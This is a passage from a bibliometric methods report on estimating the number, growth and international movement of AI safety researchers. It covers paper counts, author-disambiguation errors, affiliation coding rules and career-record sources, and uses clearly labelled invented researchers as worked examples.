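The doubling of technical staff is also less certain than it looks, because the two lists differ in coverage. The 2022 total included 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and students, while the 2025 list has hardly any. Without them, the 2022 figure is 197, so the number at listed organisations tripled. But the 2025 list also includes groups that McAleese had missed in 2022. Groups founded by 2022 account for roughly 400 of the FTEs on the 2025 list. If they had all been at their present size in 2022, the total would have grown by only about half. Most of them were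 probably smaller then, so the real growth lies between these two estimates.

### Why papers grew faster than staff

Over the same three years, the number of safety papers at conferences rose about fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. Some of this increase came from the growth of the conferences, which accepted two and a half times as many papers of all kinds in 2025 as in 2022. The rest came from a sixfold rise in the share of papers about safety.

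Staff at safety organisations can account for only a small part of that rise. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable texts were linked to a tracked organisation or funder. Across all years, about 600 of 2,300 were, which implies a share of about a third before 2026. Even if the search missed a tenth of the links, more than 80 per cent of the 2026 papers came from people with no visible link to the listed organisations and funders. McAleese similarly wrote that the number of people working on safety in academia had probably grown faster than the new organisations.

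Most of these authors probably came from other topics in machine learning. The sharpest jump, from 101 papers to 370, came in 2024, and researchers wrote most of those papers in 2023 or early 2024. A student who started a doctorate because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, would barely have begun by then. People who already knew how to get a paper into NeurIPS could publish on a new topic much sooner.

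Some of these researchers may have changed their work less than it appears from the numbers. If a group looked for ways to fool image classifiers in 2021, its papers would mostly have been classified as reliability research. If it looked for ways to fool chatbots in 2024, its papers could count as safety research, although its members and methods might be much the same. Whether they count as new alignment researchers depends on what the forecaster wants to know. An institute that needs people to attack a chatbot's safeguards could hire them immediately, but they may have no interest in studying whether a model is concealing its aims.

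Many authors also work on safety only briefly. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors in safety and ethics together, and 78 per cent of them had written only one of the papers in the dataset. Someone with one safety paper in six years may have spent a few months on it. Among the 9,634 authors whose work used only safety terms, 1,233 had two or more papers. The count of 1,233 somewhat understates the number of committed safety researchers, because a single ethics term moved an author into a mixed category.

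A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If safety papers have as many authors as MacroPolo's NeurIPS sample, 4.66 on average, the 744 papers of 2025 had about 3,500 author places. Suppose each place represents two months of full-time work:

*744 papers × 4.66 authors × 2/12 of a year ≈ 580 FTEs*

The two-month figure is a guess. One month would give about 290 FTEs, and four would give about 1,160. The same calculation for 2022 gives only 37 FTEs, when McAleese counted about 300 technical researchers. So most of those researchers' work in 2022 probably never appeared as a paper at the three conferences, and most of the effort behind the 2025 papers probably came from people he did not count. The two series rose at such different rates largely because they measure different people.

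Higher output per person may also have contributed, but none of these counts tracks the same authors from year to year. Output per person would have had to rise nearly eightfold in three years to explain the whole gap, which is very unlikely.

If this is roughly right, technical safety work in 2025 took several hundred more FTEs than McAleese's 600, mostly from many people who each spent a small part of their time on it. One of his commenters reached a similar conclusion from McAleese's revisions of past years, which had always gone upward. If that pattern held, the commenter estimated, the current total was probably too low by 50 to 100 per cent. The figure of 600 may be the better starting point for an employer, because someone who wrote one paper on jailbreaks and went back to computer vision may not be available for hire. The larger group is more useful to a funder who wants to draw more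 established researchers into the field.

### Work that conference papers miss

Conference papers are an especially poor guide to how many people work on evaluation. McAleese lists three evaluation organisations with about 100 FTEs between them: METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test advanced models, and the British government's AI Security Institute. By comparison, the entire field produced 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations in eight years.

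Much evaluation work appears instead in reports on particular models or in system cards, where companies describe their tests of new models. Even when an analyst finds these documents, they can be hard to use for tracing careers, because some name only the organisation and others list hundreds of contributors without making clear who tested the model and who built it. An evaluator like Zhao could do two years of important work without a byline that distinguishes her from the engineers.

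Alignment researchers also publish a lot on forums. A comment under McAleese's 2022 post cites an analysis in which the combined number of new Alignment Forum posts and preprints grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, with posts growing much faster than preprints. Forum posts often appear under pseudonyms and rarely give an affiliation, so an analyst who includes them will count more researchers but may not know their employer or country.

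Searches aimed at particular groups also have gaps. A commenter on the LessWrong citation search pointed out missing work from *Transformer Circuits*, a website where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. The search had missed two of its papers because their preprint versions had almost no citations. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, in which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counted the companies' own papers, drew a similar complaint about missing interpretability papers from Google DeepMind.

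Gaps in companies' publication records matter more for safety research than for most AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used fractional counting and found that, between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities it studied produced 438 safety and reliability papers and the companies produced 255. The companies' share was 37 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for generative AI research as a whole. If companies publish less of this work in future, a forecaster could mistake the drop in papers for a fall in the number of researchers.

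### Counts by country

ETO's *AI safety* page, which uses the broad definition, has the most detailed public figures by country. It uses whole counting, so an article with authors in several countries counts once for each country. The last column covers highly cited articles, which ETO defines as the top tenth of each year's articles by citations.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles |
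|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 |

These figures are a poor measure of how many alignment or evaluation researchers each country has. Germany comes out slightly ahead of Britain, although Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute are all based in London. ETO's definition probably raises Germany's figure by including research on cars and industrial machines. China's total is too low because ETO covers only articles with English titles and abstracts.

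A forecaster who combined ETO's two editions would see a decline in American safety research that did not happen. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, 30 per cent of them with American authors, or about 13,500. The later page gives 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024. The field was much larger in 2024 than in 2018, so the count should have risen. ETO's sources or its way of matching authors to countries must have changed.

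ETO's classifier is also better suited to counting articles than to finding people. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its database, staff developed it using 2,806 hand-labelled articles, and when two people labelled the same articles they agreed on only 75 per cent. In tests the classifier found 79.8 per cent of the safety articles, and 73.1 per cent of those it picked out were correct. At those rates, if there were 1,000 true safety articles, it would find 798 and add about 294 wrong ones. The total of 1,092 is only 9 per cent too high because the wrong articles nearly offset the missed ones. A list of authors drawn from those articles would still lack some safety researchers and contain many people from other fields. The errors may be worse in practice, since safety articles are only about 2 per cent of AI research and the hand-labelled articles came from places where they were more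 common.

ETO also applies the classifier to works in OpenAlex, as the *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay explains, so an analyst can go from a safety article to its authors' records. Before tracing those authors, it would be worth checking by hand at least the ones with a single safety article, because one wrong label would put them in the wrong field.

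## Turning names and affiliations on papers into dated careers

After choosing which researchers to trace, an analyst has to find each person's papers, establish where the person worked when each one came out, and decide which changes of affiliation count as moves. Analysts follow different rules at each stage, and their choices can change the number of moves they count severalfold.

### Grouping papers by author

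A disambiguation program usually starts by grouping papers whose author names could belong to one person. For Zhao Lan, the invented evaluator, the group would include every paper under the name "Lan Zhao", "Zhao Lan" or "L. Zhao", including papers by other people. Comparing papers only within a group saves a lot of computing, but a common name still requires many comparisons, since a thousand papers by authors called L. Zhao make 499,500 pairs.

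The program then looks for evidence that the two papers in a pair have the same author. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues used an algorithm by Caron and van Eck that awards points for similarities in names, e-mail addresses, affiliations, co-authors, funding, subjects, journals and references. OpenAlex uses a machine learning model that, according to its *Disambiguation* page, weighs much the same evidence: names, co-authors, institutions, topics, citations and, if the paper includes one, the author's ORCID identifier.

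The table applies an invented scoring system to three pairs of papers. The program joins a pair that scores at least 10 points.

| Evidence | Points | Two of Zhao's Pittsburgh papers | Zhao's last Pittsburgh paper and first London paper | Zhao's London paper and a Shanghai paper by another Lan Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same full name | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Co-author names in common | 4 each | 4 | 0 | 8 |
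| Same institution | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Same narrow topic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One paper cites the other | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Same e-mail address | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 25 | 7 | 12 |

The program correctly joins the two Pittsburgh papers. It fails to connect Zhao's London paper to her earlier work, because she changed her employer, co-authors and e-mail address at the same time. It also wrongly joins the London paper to her namesake's, because both papers list a Wei Zhang and a Yang Liu, although these are four different people. No threshold fixes both errors, since lowering it to 7 would reunite Zhao's papers but keep the false match, and raising it to 13 would remove the false match but leave her papers split.

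Finally, the program clusters the joined pairs into author records. In the simplest version, if it joins paper A to paper B and paper B to paper C, all three go into one record, even if A and C have nothing in common. A single wrong link can therefore merge two long careers. Some of these errors are easy to detect because one person can't be two authors of the same paper. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (Porter, 2026) set aside any researcher who seemed to have two author records on one paper, since at least one of the records had to belong to somebody else, usually a co-author with the same surname.

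ORCID identifiers would settle many doubtful cases, but most authors' names still appear without one. According to OpenAlex's *ORCID* page, about 4 in 10 authorships (one author's place on one paper) since 2023 have an identifier, compared with about 1 in 20 before 2010. When OpenAlex matches a new paper, it uses identifiers supplied by publishers and repositories but doesn't look people up in the ORCID registry. Nor does it add an author's older papers because a new one has an identifier. As identifiers become more common, databases should correctly connect more papers by researchers who move, so measured mobility could rise even if researchers move no more often.

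Author records also change when a database improves its software. OpenAlex replaced every author identifier in 2023, when it introduced a new matching model. Portenoy (2023), in *Announcing the New OpenAlex Author Data*, described the model as a great help against split errors. In September 2026, OpenAlex merged profiles into larger ones with the same ORCID. An analyst who compares this year's moves with last year's should therefore take both from the same dated copy of the database, because otherwise some of the difference will come from changes in the software.

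### Common Chinese and Korean names

Romanised Chinese names are hard to tell apart because they omit the characters and tones. The given names 伟, 薇 and 维, for example, all become "Wei" in an English-language paper. In South Korea, a large part of the population shares a few surnames, above all Kim, Lee and Park. Initials add to the ambiguity, since "J. Kim" could be Ji-hoon, Jae-won or Jin-ah. One Korean surname can also have several spellings, such as Lee, Yi and Rhee, so a program may split one person's papers into separate careers as well as merge several people's papers into one.

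Common names also weaken the other evidence. A shared co-author called Wei Zhang proves much less than one with a rare name, which is how the invented program confused the two Lan Zhaos. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* points to a likely merge error in OpenAlex, where a record for Xiaohong Chen has a mixture of names and affiliations and 19,030 publications, equivalent to more than one a day for forty years.

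Programs that demand strong evidence make the opposite mistake of splitting one author into several. Caron and van Eck's algorithm tends to do this to authors with East Asian names. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues found that an unusually large share of mobile authors in China, South Korea and Taiwan seemed to belong to two countries from their first year of publishing. The pattern weakened when they required a minimum number of papers per author, which suggests that split records caused some of it. An estimate of how many researchers China loses could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which database the analyst used.

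### How errors hide moves and invent them

If a program puts Zhao's London paper in a separate record, she appears as two people, one who stops publishing in the United States in 2025 and another who first publishes in Britain in 2026. The forecaster then counts her move as one researcher leaving the field and a new one entering it. Britain's total is still right, but the country appears to train more of its own researchers than it does.

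People who move are especially likely to have their papers split across several author records, because programs treat a shared affiliation as evidence that two papers have the same author. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates mobility for this reason. Researchers are probably easiest to lose when they change country, employer and collaborators together, as many PhD graduates do when they join a company abroad. Split records are also common in OpenAlex. Porter, an employee of the company behind a rival database, found that 35 per cent of the researchers he matched at 30 institutions had more than one OpenAlex author record.

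A split record can also make an experienced researcher look like a newcomer. In biomedicine, the last author of a paper is usually the head of the laboratory. Zhou and Sun (2024), in *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition*, studied 5.8 million biomedical authors in OpenAlex who had been last author at least once. About 62 per cent appeared to have reached that position in their first year of publishing. Zhou and Sun attribute this to disambiguation errors, and the pattern was weaker among authors with an ORCID. But even among ORCID holders who became last authors within five years, about 40 per cent appeared to have done so in their first year, so there may be other causes too.

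Merge errors can make researchers appear to move when they haven't. If Zhao shared a record with her Shanghai namesake, she would appear to move back and forth between continents, because the two women's papers would alternate. In a real case, Summers (2024) reported in *ORCID assignment*, a message to an OpenAlex mailing list, that a paper by Abby King of the University of Haifa carried the ORCID of Abby King of Stanford, a different person who had never worked in Haifa. An analyst following the Stanford researcher by her ORCID could have counted a move to Israel.

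A single misattributed paper can cause this, because OpenAlex computes an author's affiliations from the papers in their record. The error is easy to undo, since removing the paper from the record also removes any institution that appeared only on that paper.

### Matching affiliations to institutions and countries

Authors write the same affiliation in many ways, so a database has to link variants such as "Dept. of CS, CMU, Pittsburgh" and "Carnegie Mellon University" to the same institution. OpenAlex matches the printed text to countries and to institutions in ROR, a public registry of research organisations. An analyst can check doubtful matches against the original text. Some studies need a more precise location than the country. *Scholarly migration within Mexico* (2020), for example, used an algorithm to group addresses below the national level to track moves between Mexican states.

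Some institutions have nearly the same name. There is a Northeastern University in Boston and another in Shenyang, China, and confusing them would place an author in the wrong country. An address may also name a company without giving a city. If the program then uses the location of the head office, as MacroPolo chose to do, Zhao's move to London won't appear in the data.

Publishers' records sometimes attach every institution on a paper to every author. Porter found this error common enough to distort results. To detect it, Porter checked whether the average number of institutions per author equalled the paper's total, for papers with more than three institutions. Without such a check, if a London laboratory and universities in four other countries published a joint report, each author could appear to work in all five countries.

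When a paper has no usable affiliation, OpenAlex can infer one from the author's most recent papers, according to Stanford HAI. This works well for people who haven't moved, but an affiliation copied from earlier papers can't reveal a move. If the publisher of Zhao's first London paper had left out her address, the database could have filled in Pittsburgh and listed her there until her next paper. Analysts should exclude inferred affiliations where possible and never treat one as evidence that somebody stayed.

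### Papers with no known country

For many AI papers, even inference doesn't supply a country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* could not assign one to 39.3 per cent of AI publications from 2024, or about 101,000 of 258,000. It describes this figure as a spike that probably reflects changes in metadata coverage. More generally, it attributes missing countries to papers that omit institution names or give them in no standard form, papers signed collectively by groups, databases that label document types inconsistently, some authors having published little else, and shortcomings in the platform itself.

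Several of these reasons apply especially to alignment and evaluation. Companies may sign their reports as a team, and newcomers have few earlier papers from which to infer an address. Preprints are probably another weak point, because about a quarter of the 2024 AI publications were in repositories such as arXiv, whose entries often lack machine-readable affiliations.

Publications with no known country can distort comparisons between countries. China had 17.8 per cent of all publications and the United States 7.3 per cent. Among publications with a known country, the shares were about 29 and 12 per cent. Neither pair of figures is reliable if one country's papers are missing affiliations more often than the other's. The American share fell by 3 percentage points in 2024. A jump in the share of publications with no known country lowers every country's share, so part of that fall may be due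 to missing data.

Missing country data is most likely to leave gaps in the career records of people who publish little. Suppose that each paper has a 39.3 per cent chance of lacking a country, independently of the others. Someone who publishes one paper in a year then has a 39 per cent chance of having no location for that year, compared with 6 per cent for someone who publishes three.

### Choosing one location per year

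A researcher may publish from two countries one year and publish nothing the next, so an analyst needs rules for using papers to assign a location to each year.

The most common approach is to assign each researcher the country that appears most often on their papers each year, as Akbaritabar and colleagues do. This limits the effect of one stray paper, but it requires a rule for ties, such as keeping the previous year's country. *The demography of the peripatetic researcher* (2019) instead followed the main affiliation addresses on more than 62 million publications in the Web of Science, a large commercial database. It took main affiliations in three different countries as a sign that a researcher had moved internationally more than once.

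Joint affiliations are harder to interpret, because an author who lists Spain and Germany on one paper may be moving, visiting or holding two part-time posts. An analyst can use the address listed first, credit half the author to each country, or keep both countries. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues keep both and compare the set of countries in one publishing year with the set in the next. They classify a researcher as a migrant, rather than a traveller, only if the old country drops out of the set when a new one enters it.

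Analysts also have to decide how to treat years without papers. If someone publishes from Spain in 2020 and from the United States in 2022, the analyst can assign 2021 to Spain, assign it to the United States, or leave it blank. Authors who publish in only one year can't show a move between years, so *International Scientific Migration and Collaboration Patterns Following a Bibliometrics Line of Investigation* (2012) left them out.

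The last rule is the minimum stay, the time someone must spend in a new country before the analyst counts a move. A long minimum excludes visits and stray papers, but it also excludes short, real moves and delays the recording of recent ones.

### One career under two sets of rules

Another invented researcher, Elena Marín, shows how much these choices matter. She does her PhD in Spain, visits a German laboratory for three months in 2019 and moves permanently to the United States in January 2021. She publishes eight papers between 2017 and 2023.

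Under the loose rules, the analyst takes the papers in order, uses the new country for a joint affiliation, ignores gaps, and counts every change of country as a move. Under the strict rules, the analyst uses the most frequent country in each year, gives half a point to each country in a joint affiliation, and keeps the previous year's country when there is a tie or no paper. A move then counts only if Marín stays in the new country for at least two years.

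| Paper | Printed address | Loose rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Spain | Spain | Spain |
| June 2018 | Spain | Spain | Spain |
| February 2019 | Spain | Spain | Spain |
| October 2019 | Spain and Germany | Germany (move 1) | Spain, by 1.5 points to 0.5 |
| May 2020 | Spain | Spain (move 2) | Spain |
| None in 2021 | – | – | Spain, carried forward |
| April 2022 | United States | United States (move 3) | United States (move 1) |
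| February 2023 | Spain | Spain (move 4) | United States, after a tie |
| September 2023 | United States | United States (move 5) | United States |

The loose rules give five moves, including two returns to Spain. The later "return" comes only from an old manuscript from Spain that took a long time to be published. The strict rules correctly give one move but date it to 2022, a year late. Filling the empty year with the later country would give the right date here, but the date would be too early for someone who moved in January 2022. With a minimum stay of three years, Marín would not count as having moved until another year of papers from the United States appeared.

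Robinson-Garcia and colleagues' rules would classify Marín as a migrant because the United States replaces Spain on her papers in 2022. But if the old Spanish manuscript had also come out in 2022, her papers would list both countries that year and only the United States the next. The rules would then classify her as a traveller, although she had emigrated for good. Some of the many travellers in their data may therefore be emigrants with one late paper from their home country.

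### The study of 157,471 researchers in India

Siraj and colleagues used fairly loose rules, with no stated minimum stay, to trace 157,471 researchers who had published from India at some point. They ordered each researcher's papers by date and treated successive papers from the same institution as evidence of a continuous affiliation. They excluded papers that followed a gap more than three standard deviations above the researcher's average. They sorted the people who left by first destination (the United States, the European Union or another high-income country) and by whether they later returned.

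In Siraj and colleagues' data, 44.6 per cent of the researchers had never published from abroad, 38.2 per cent had started their careers abroad, and 17.2 per cent had started in India and then left. They removed those who had started abroad, which left 97,309 people. Of these, 28 per cent, or about 27,000, had moved abroad, typically seven years after their first paper. More than 73 per cent of those who moved had not returned. They make up about one in five of the researchers who started in India.

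The return figures are not fully consistent. The study also reports that about 65 per cent of those who moved to the United States settled there, compared with 64 per cent for the European Union and 63 per cent elsewhere. The overall share can't be 73 per cent if all three of these shares are lower. The study's breakdown of movers by destination does add up to 73 per cent, so that figure is probably right, and the other three may be errors or be calculated on a different basis.

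Siraj and colleagues set no minimum stay and acknowledge that they may have misclassified some short visits. Counting visits as moves would distort both headline results, overstating the share of people who moved and understating the share of movers who had not returned. If 3,000 of the roughly 7,200 returnees had only been visiting another country, counting them as having stayed in India would lower the share who moved from 28 to 25 per cent. The share of movers who had not returned would rise from 73 to 83 per cent, because their number would stay the same while the total number of movers fell.

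The requirement of at least ten papers probably raises the share who moved. In Robinson-Garcia and colleagues' worldwide data, 3.5 per cent of authors with two papers were internationally mobile, compared with 20.5 per cent of those with more than ten. Some of this difference arises because moves are easier to detect among people who publish more. The 28 per cent describes established, productive researchers and is probably too high as an estimate for everyone who publishes from India.

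The rule about long gaps probably matters less. If someone moved abroad and took years to publish again, the rule could remove their first foreign paper, which is the earliest evidence of the move. But when a researcher has ten or fewer gaps, none can be more than three standard deviations above the average, so the rule affects only researchers with at least 12 papers.

Errors in the author records can also hide moves or create false ones. If an emigrant's foreign papers are in a separate record, that person seems never to have left India. If one record combines a researcher in India with a namesake in America, the alternating addresses look like a departure and a return. Even with accurate records, recent emigrants count as not having returned, although some of them will.

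The most important rule is probably that the first paper determines where a career begins. This rule excluded more than twice as many researchers as there were movers in the study. Some of those excluded are presumably Indians who left as students and later came home. If a quarter of those excluded were, counting them as returnees would reduce the share of movers who had not returned from 73 to about 47 per cent. Adding the students who left and never published from India would raise the share again, but publication records can't show how many there were.

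## Adding degrees and jobs from career records

Papers don't show when someone started a job or where they took their first degree, so analysts look these up in other records, such as CVs and conference profiles. People keep those records for purposes besides forecasting, and these purposes largely determine what is missing. Researchers write CVs to get hired, and fill in conference profiles so that the organisers don't send their papers to close colleagues for review.

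| Record | Who maintains it | Whom it covers | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal page or CV | The researcher | Mostly academics and people looking for work | Out of date; leaves out short or unsuccessful jobs |
| LinkedIn or similar profile | The user, though data companies sell copies | Many company staff, including people who never publish | Vague or inflated job titles; uneven coverage of countries |
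| ORCID record | The researcher, sometimes with help from an employer | Millions of researchers, disproportionately young | Missing degrees and jobs |
| OpenReview profile | The researcher | Authors and reviewers at conferences that use the site | Older jobs and internships missing |
| Thesis database | Universities and database companies | People who finished a doctorate at a participating university | Nothing after the degree |
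| Alumni list | The university or training programme | Its own graduates | Loses touch with people, especially those who change field |

CVs usually have the most detail. But *Towards a global scientific brain* (2016) described CVs and biographies as limited in scope, coverage and accuracy, and needing a lot of cleaning before use in a large study. Language models have since made the cleaning much easier.

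LinkedIn is more useful for finding evaluators, because company staff often have a profile but no papers. Its coverage of China is poor. LinkedIn closed its main Chinese service in 2021, so Chinese researchers who have worked abroad are probably more likely to keep a profile than those who stayed. An analyst who relied on it would overstate how many researchers leave China.

Thesis databases miss anyone who drops out of a PhD to join an AI company. Alumni lists cover later jobs for people who stay in touch. If a fellowship in alignment research listed its alumni at well-known laboratories but lost track of those who went back to ordinary software jobs, the share who stayed in the field would look much too high.

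### ORCID and the Australian talent tracker

ORCID records are free to use and already linked to many papers. Their main problem is that researchers fill them in voluntarily. *An Evaluation of Researchers' Migration Patterns in Europe using Digital Trace Data* (2023) followed 861,752 people with ORCID records, and only about 60 per cent had entered any education.

The gaps are systematic. In *Measuring Scientific Brain Drain with Hubs and Authorities*, Urbinati et al. (2019) noted that ORCID over-represents younger researchers and that members entered much of their history years after the event. Recorded moves also fell after 2014, possibly because people hadn't yet updated their records. *Discovering Scholarly Orphans Using ORCID* (2017) found China, Japan, Russia and Germany under-represented, but membership was growing fast and the pattern may have changed since. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues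 cite a comparison in which ORCID had a higher share of mobile researchers than publication data did. ORCID may record moves that don't show up in papers, or people who move may be more likely to keep an ORCID record.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, used ORCID to build the talent-flow part of its Critical Technology Tracker. ASPI (2023) took the most cited quarter of papers from 2018 to 2022 in each of 44 technologies, extracted up to ten authors per paper, and looked up the ORCID identifiers printed with their names. It then recorded where each person took their undergraduate and postgraduate degrees and where they worked most recently.

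In machine learning, ASPI started with 349,189 authors, found ORCID identifiers for 85,432 and could build complete careers for 14,605, or about 4 per cent. At that rate, the 1,233 authors whom Roytburg and Miller found with two or more safety papers would yield about 52 complete careers, too few to divide among countries.

Fourteen thousand careers are enough to estimate shares in machine learning as a whole, but only if researchers with incomplete records resemble those with complete ones. Suppose equal numbers of authors trained in China and America, but 3 per cent of the Chinese-trained authors and 6 per cent of the American-trained authors had complete records. China would appear to have trained half as many researchers as America, however large the sample.

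ASPI also warns that its charts do not follow individuals through all three stages. If 100 people go from China to America for a PhD and 100 go from America to China for work, they may be the same people, or the Chinese students may have stayed in America while 100 Americans left for China. An analyst with the underlying records can tell which happened.

The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) reports that the tracker covered 74 technologies by the end of 2025. Across all of them, the United States employed the largest share of the researchers who wrote the most cited 1 per cent of papers, and of those who wrote the most cited 10 per cent.

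### OpenReview histories

OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for peer review, probably covers the people in this report better. Its guide *Entering Institutional Data* says that users cannot save a profile without at least one position, including its start date and the institution's name and country. *Signing up for OpenReview* says that researchers with no institution can register as independent, which should help to include alignment researchers who live on grants.

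How far back a profile goes depends partly on which conference its owner last submitted to. CVPR, a computer vision conference, asks for all previous and current positions. NeurIPS uses the histories to detect conflicts of interest, so it asks only that they be accurate for at least the last three years. A profile that begins in 2023 may therefore belong to someone who has worked in AI since 2010. NeurIPS also tells authors that internships should usually go in a different section.

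China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View*, an analysis on a small project website, uses these histories to sort 10,969 Chinese-affiliated researchers into 27 cohorts by the year they probably finished a PhD. It reports that 79 per cent of those with Chinese PhDs are now in China. The 2025 cohort has 1,480 people and the 2015 cohort has 164, but some of this ninefold growth comes from the sampling. Everyone in the sample published at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS between 2020 and 2025, so the 2015 graduates had to be still publishing at least five years after their PhDs, while the 2025 graduates could qualify with papers they wrote as students. Recent graduates also raise the 79 per cent figure, because they have had little time to leave.

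### Coding rules for degrees and employers

Even complete records leave some decisions to the analyst, who should write down the rules for them before looking anyone up. Otherwise the analyst can too easily settle doubtful cases in favour of the expected result. MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker has clear rules. It uses the first degree as a proxy for origin, and the highest degree earned or under way for graduate training. If an author lists several affiliations, it uses the one that matches the e-mail address on the paper. It records the country where the author works separately from the country of the employer's headquarters, which is better than choosing one.

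Sana Qureshi, another invented researcher, went to school in Pakistan, earned a bachelor's degree in Singapore and a master's in Canada, and is now doing a PhD at Oxford. She also works part-time at a US office of the Chinese company Tencent. Her latest paper lists Oxford first and Tencent second, and gives a Tencent e-mail address.

| What the analyst wants to know | Rule | Qureshi's country |
|---|---|---|
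| Origin | Secondary school | Pakistan |
| Origin | First degree (MacroPolo and ASPI) | Singapore |
| Graduate training | Highest degree completed | Canada |
| Graduate training | Highest degree earned or under way (MacroPolo) | United Kingdom |
| Workplace | First affiliation listed (ASPI) | United Kingdom |
| Workplace | Affiliation matching the e-mail address (MacroPolo) | United States |
| Employer's nationality | Headquarters | China |

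None of these answers is wrong, but a forecaster who combined two datasets with different rules could wrongly count her as having moved from Britain to America. The e-mail rule also needs a fallback for authors who give a Gmail address or a company address that doesn't show which office they work in.

Smaller rules also affect the results. If someone has two degrees at the same level, ASPI uses the later one. This is sensible for PhDs, since the later one is more likely to be relevant to the person's research, but it would count a Brazilian who took a second bachelor's degree in Portugal as Portuguese by origin. MacroPolo counts Hong Kong as part of China and puts Russia in Asia, so its regional totals won't match those of a study that puts Russia in Europe. Analysts should also record when they looked someone up, so that readers know when a "current" job was current.

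MacroPolo separately notes whether each author is still a graduate student. A forecaster should keep this distinction, because a student at Stanford contributes to American research today but may take a first job in any country.

### From PhD programmes to AI companies

Analysts can use records of degrees and jobs to study how people move from one to the other. Fry and Glennon (2025) did this in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, a working paper revised in March 2026, for 1,757 people who earned PhDs at twenty leading American universities between 2014 and 2018. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had found these people by searching the full text of dissertations in ProQuest, a commercial thesis database, for AI terms and removing false matches. The center then collected their degrees, internships and jobs.

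Fry and Glennon added publications from OpenAlex and information on 1,408 doctoral advisers. They also surveyed the graduates and advisers and interviewed five people. About 14 per cent of the graduates they e-mailed (roughly 220 people) and about 10 per cent of the advisers completed the survey.

They divide the pathway into three stages. In the first, students find an adviser. Immigrants are defined as people with a first degree from outside the United States. They were 13 to 15 percentage points more likely than Americans to have an immigrant adviser, after controls for publications, earlier company work, university and department. Advisers from a student's own country can often judge its universities and grades better than other advisers can. In the survey, 60 per cent of immigrants had known their adviser before the PhD, compared with 45 per cent of Americans.

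The second stage is contact with companies during the PhD. Immigrants were 18 points more likely to do an industry internship, and the gap was about 22 points for students from low- and middle-income Asian countries, nearly all of them from India or China. In the last stage, graduates take their first job:

| First degree from | Graduates | First job in industry | First job at a "top" AI employer |
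|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 839 | 51% | 26% |
| Low- and middle-income Asia | 522 | 70% | 51% |
| Other countries | 396 | 58% | 38% |

The Asian graduates were still more likely to join companies after the study controlled for publications, earlier company work and adviser characteristics. Internships seem to explain part of the difference. Among graduates who joined top AI employers, 39 per cent of the Asian graduates had done so without an internship, compared with 50 per cent of the others. But students who already want a company job are more likely to look for an internship, and the Asian students reported stronger interest in industry before they started. The study therefore can't show how many more graduates would join companies if universities arranged more internships.

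These differences matter for a forecast because a fall in foreign enrolment would affect some employers more than others. If half of the Asian group had never come and everyone else had made the same choices, there would have been 15 per cent fewer graduates overall and 21 per cent fewer whose first job was at a top AI employer.

The list of top employers is dated, however. Fry and Glennon combined five large technology companies with firms that rated well as AI employers in 2018, so the list includes Disney and Wells Fargo but not OpenAI. The sample also excludes people without a public career history.

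The survey provides a rare check on the first-degree proxy, which had correctly labelled 98 per cent of the Americans who replied but only 81 per cent of the immigrants, presumably because many of the rest of the immigrants had come to America for college or earlier. If those rates held for the whole sample, the true immigrant share would be about 64 per cent, not the proxy's 52 per cent. The correction is rough because so few people replied, but it suggests that the proxy misses a substantial number of immigrants.

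### Moves between companies

Professional profiles can also show moves between employers that don't appear in publications. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records from Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data. They translated foreign-language job titles and descriptions into English, then searched the titles and descriptions for 213 terms, such as "machine learning" and "PyTorch". They counted a job as an AI job if it had at least one match, so jobs without usable text were counted as non-AI jobs.

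The list is broad and includes "fraud detection", "semiconductor" and "virtual reality", so a technician at a chip factory could count as an AI worker. It has no term specifically for safety, alignment or evaluation. Many researchers at AI companies have the title "member of technical staff", which matches nothing on the list, so they would count as non-AI workers unless they had added a description that does match.

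Li and colleagues count a move when two consecutive jobs in someone's history are at companies with different ultimate owners. They date the move by the year the new job starts and assign it to the AI or non-AI network based on the job the person left. A physicist's move from an oil company to an AI team is therefore in the non-AI network, while a machine learning engineer's move from a bank to a job selling insurance is in the AI network. The data show where AI workers go, but are much less useful for estimating how many people enter AI work.

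*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used American records from the same supplier but labelled people instead of jobs. Anyone who has held a matching job counts as AI talent, and two companies are linked if one has hired such a person from the other within five years. Someone who had a machine learning job in 2012 and had been a sales manager since would still count when they changed companies in 2020. Li and colleagues would put that move in the non-AI network.

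Li and colleagues turn the moves into a separate network for each year, in which companies are the nodes and the number of workers moving from one to another is the weight of the link. They rank companies by PageRank, a measure that gives more credit for hiring from companies that are themselves central:

*PR(i) = (1 − α) / N + α × Σ [PR(j) × w(j,i) / s(j)]*

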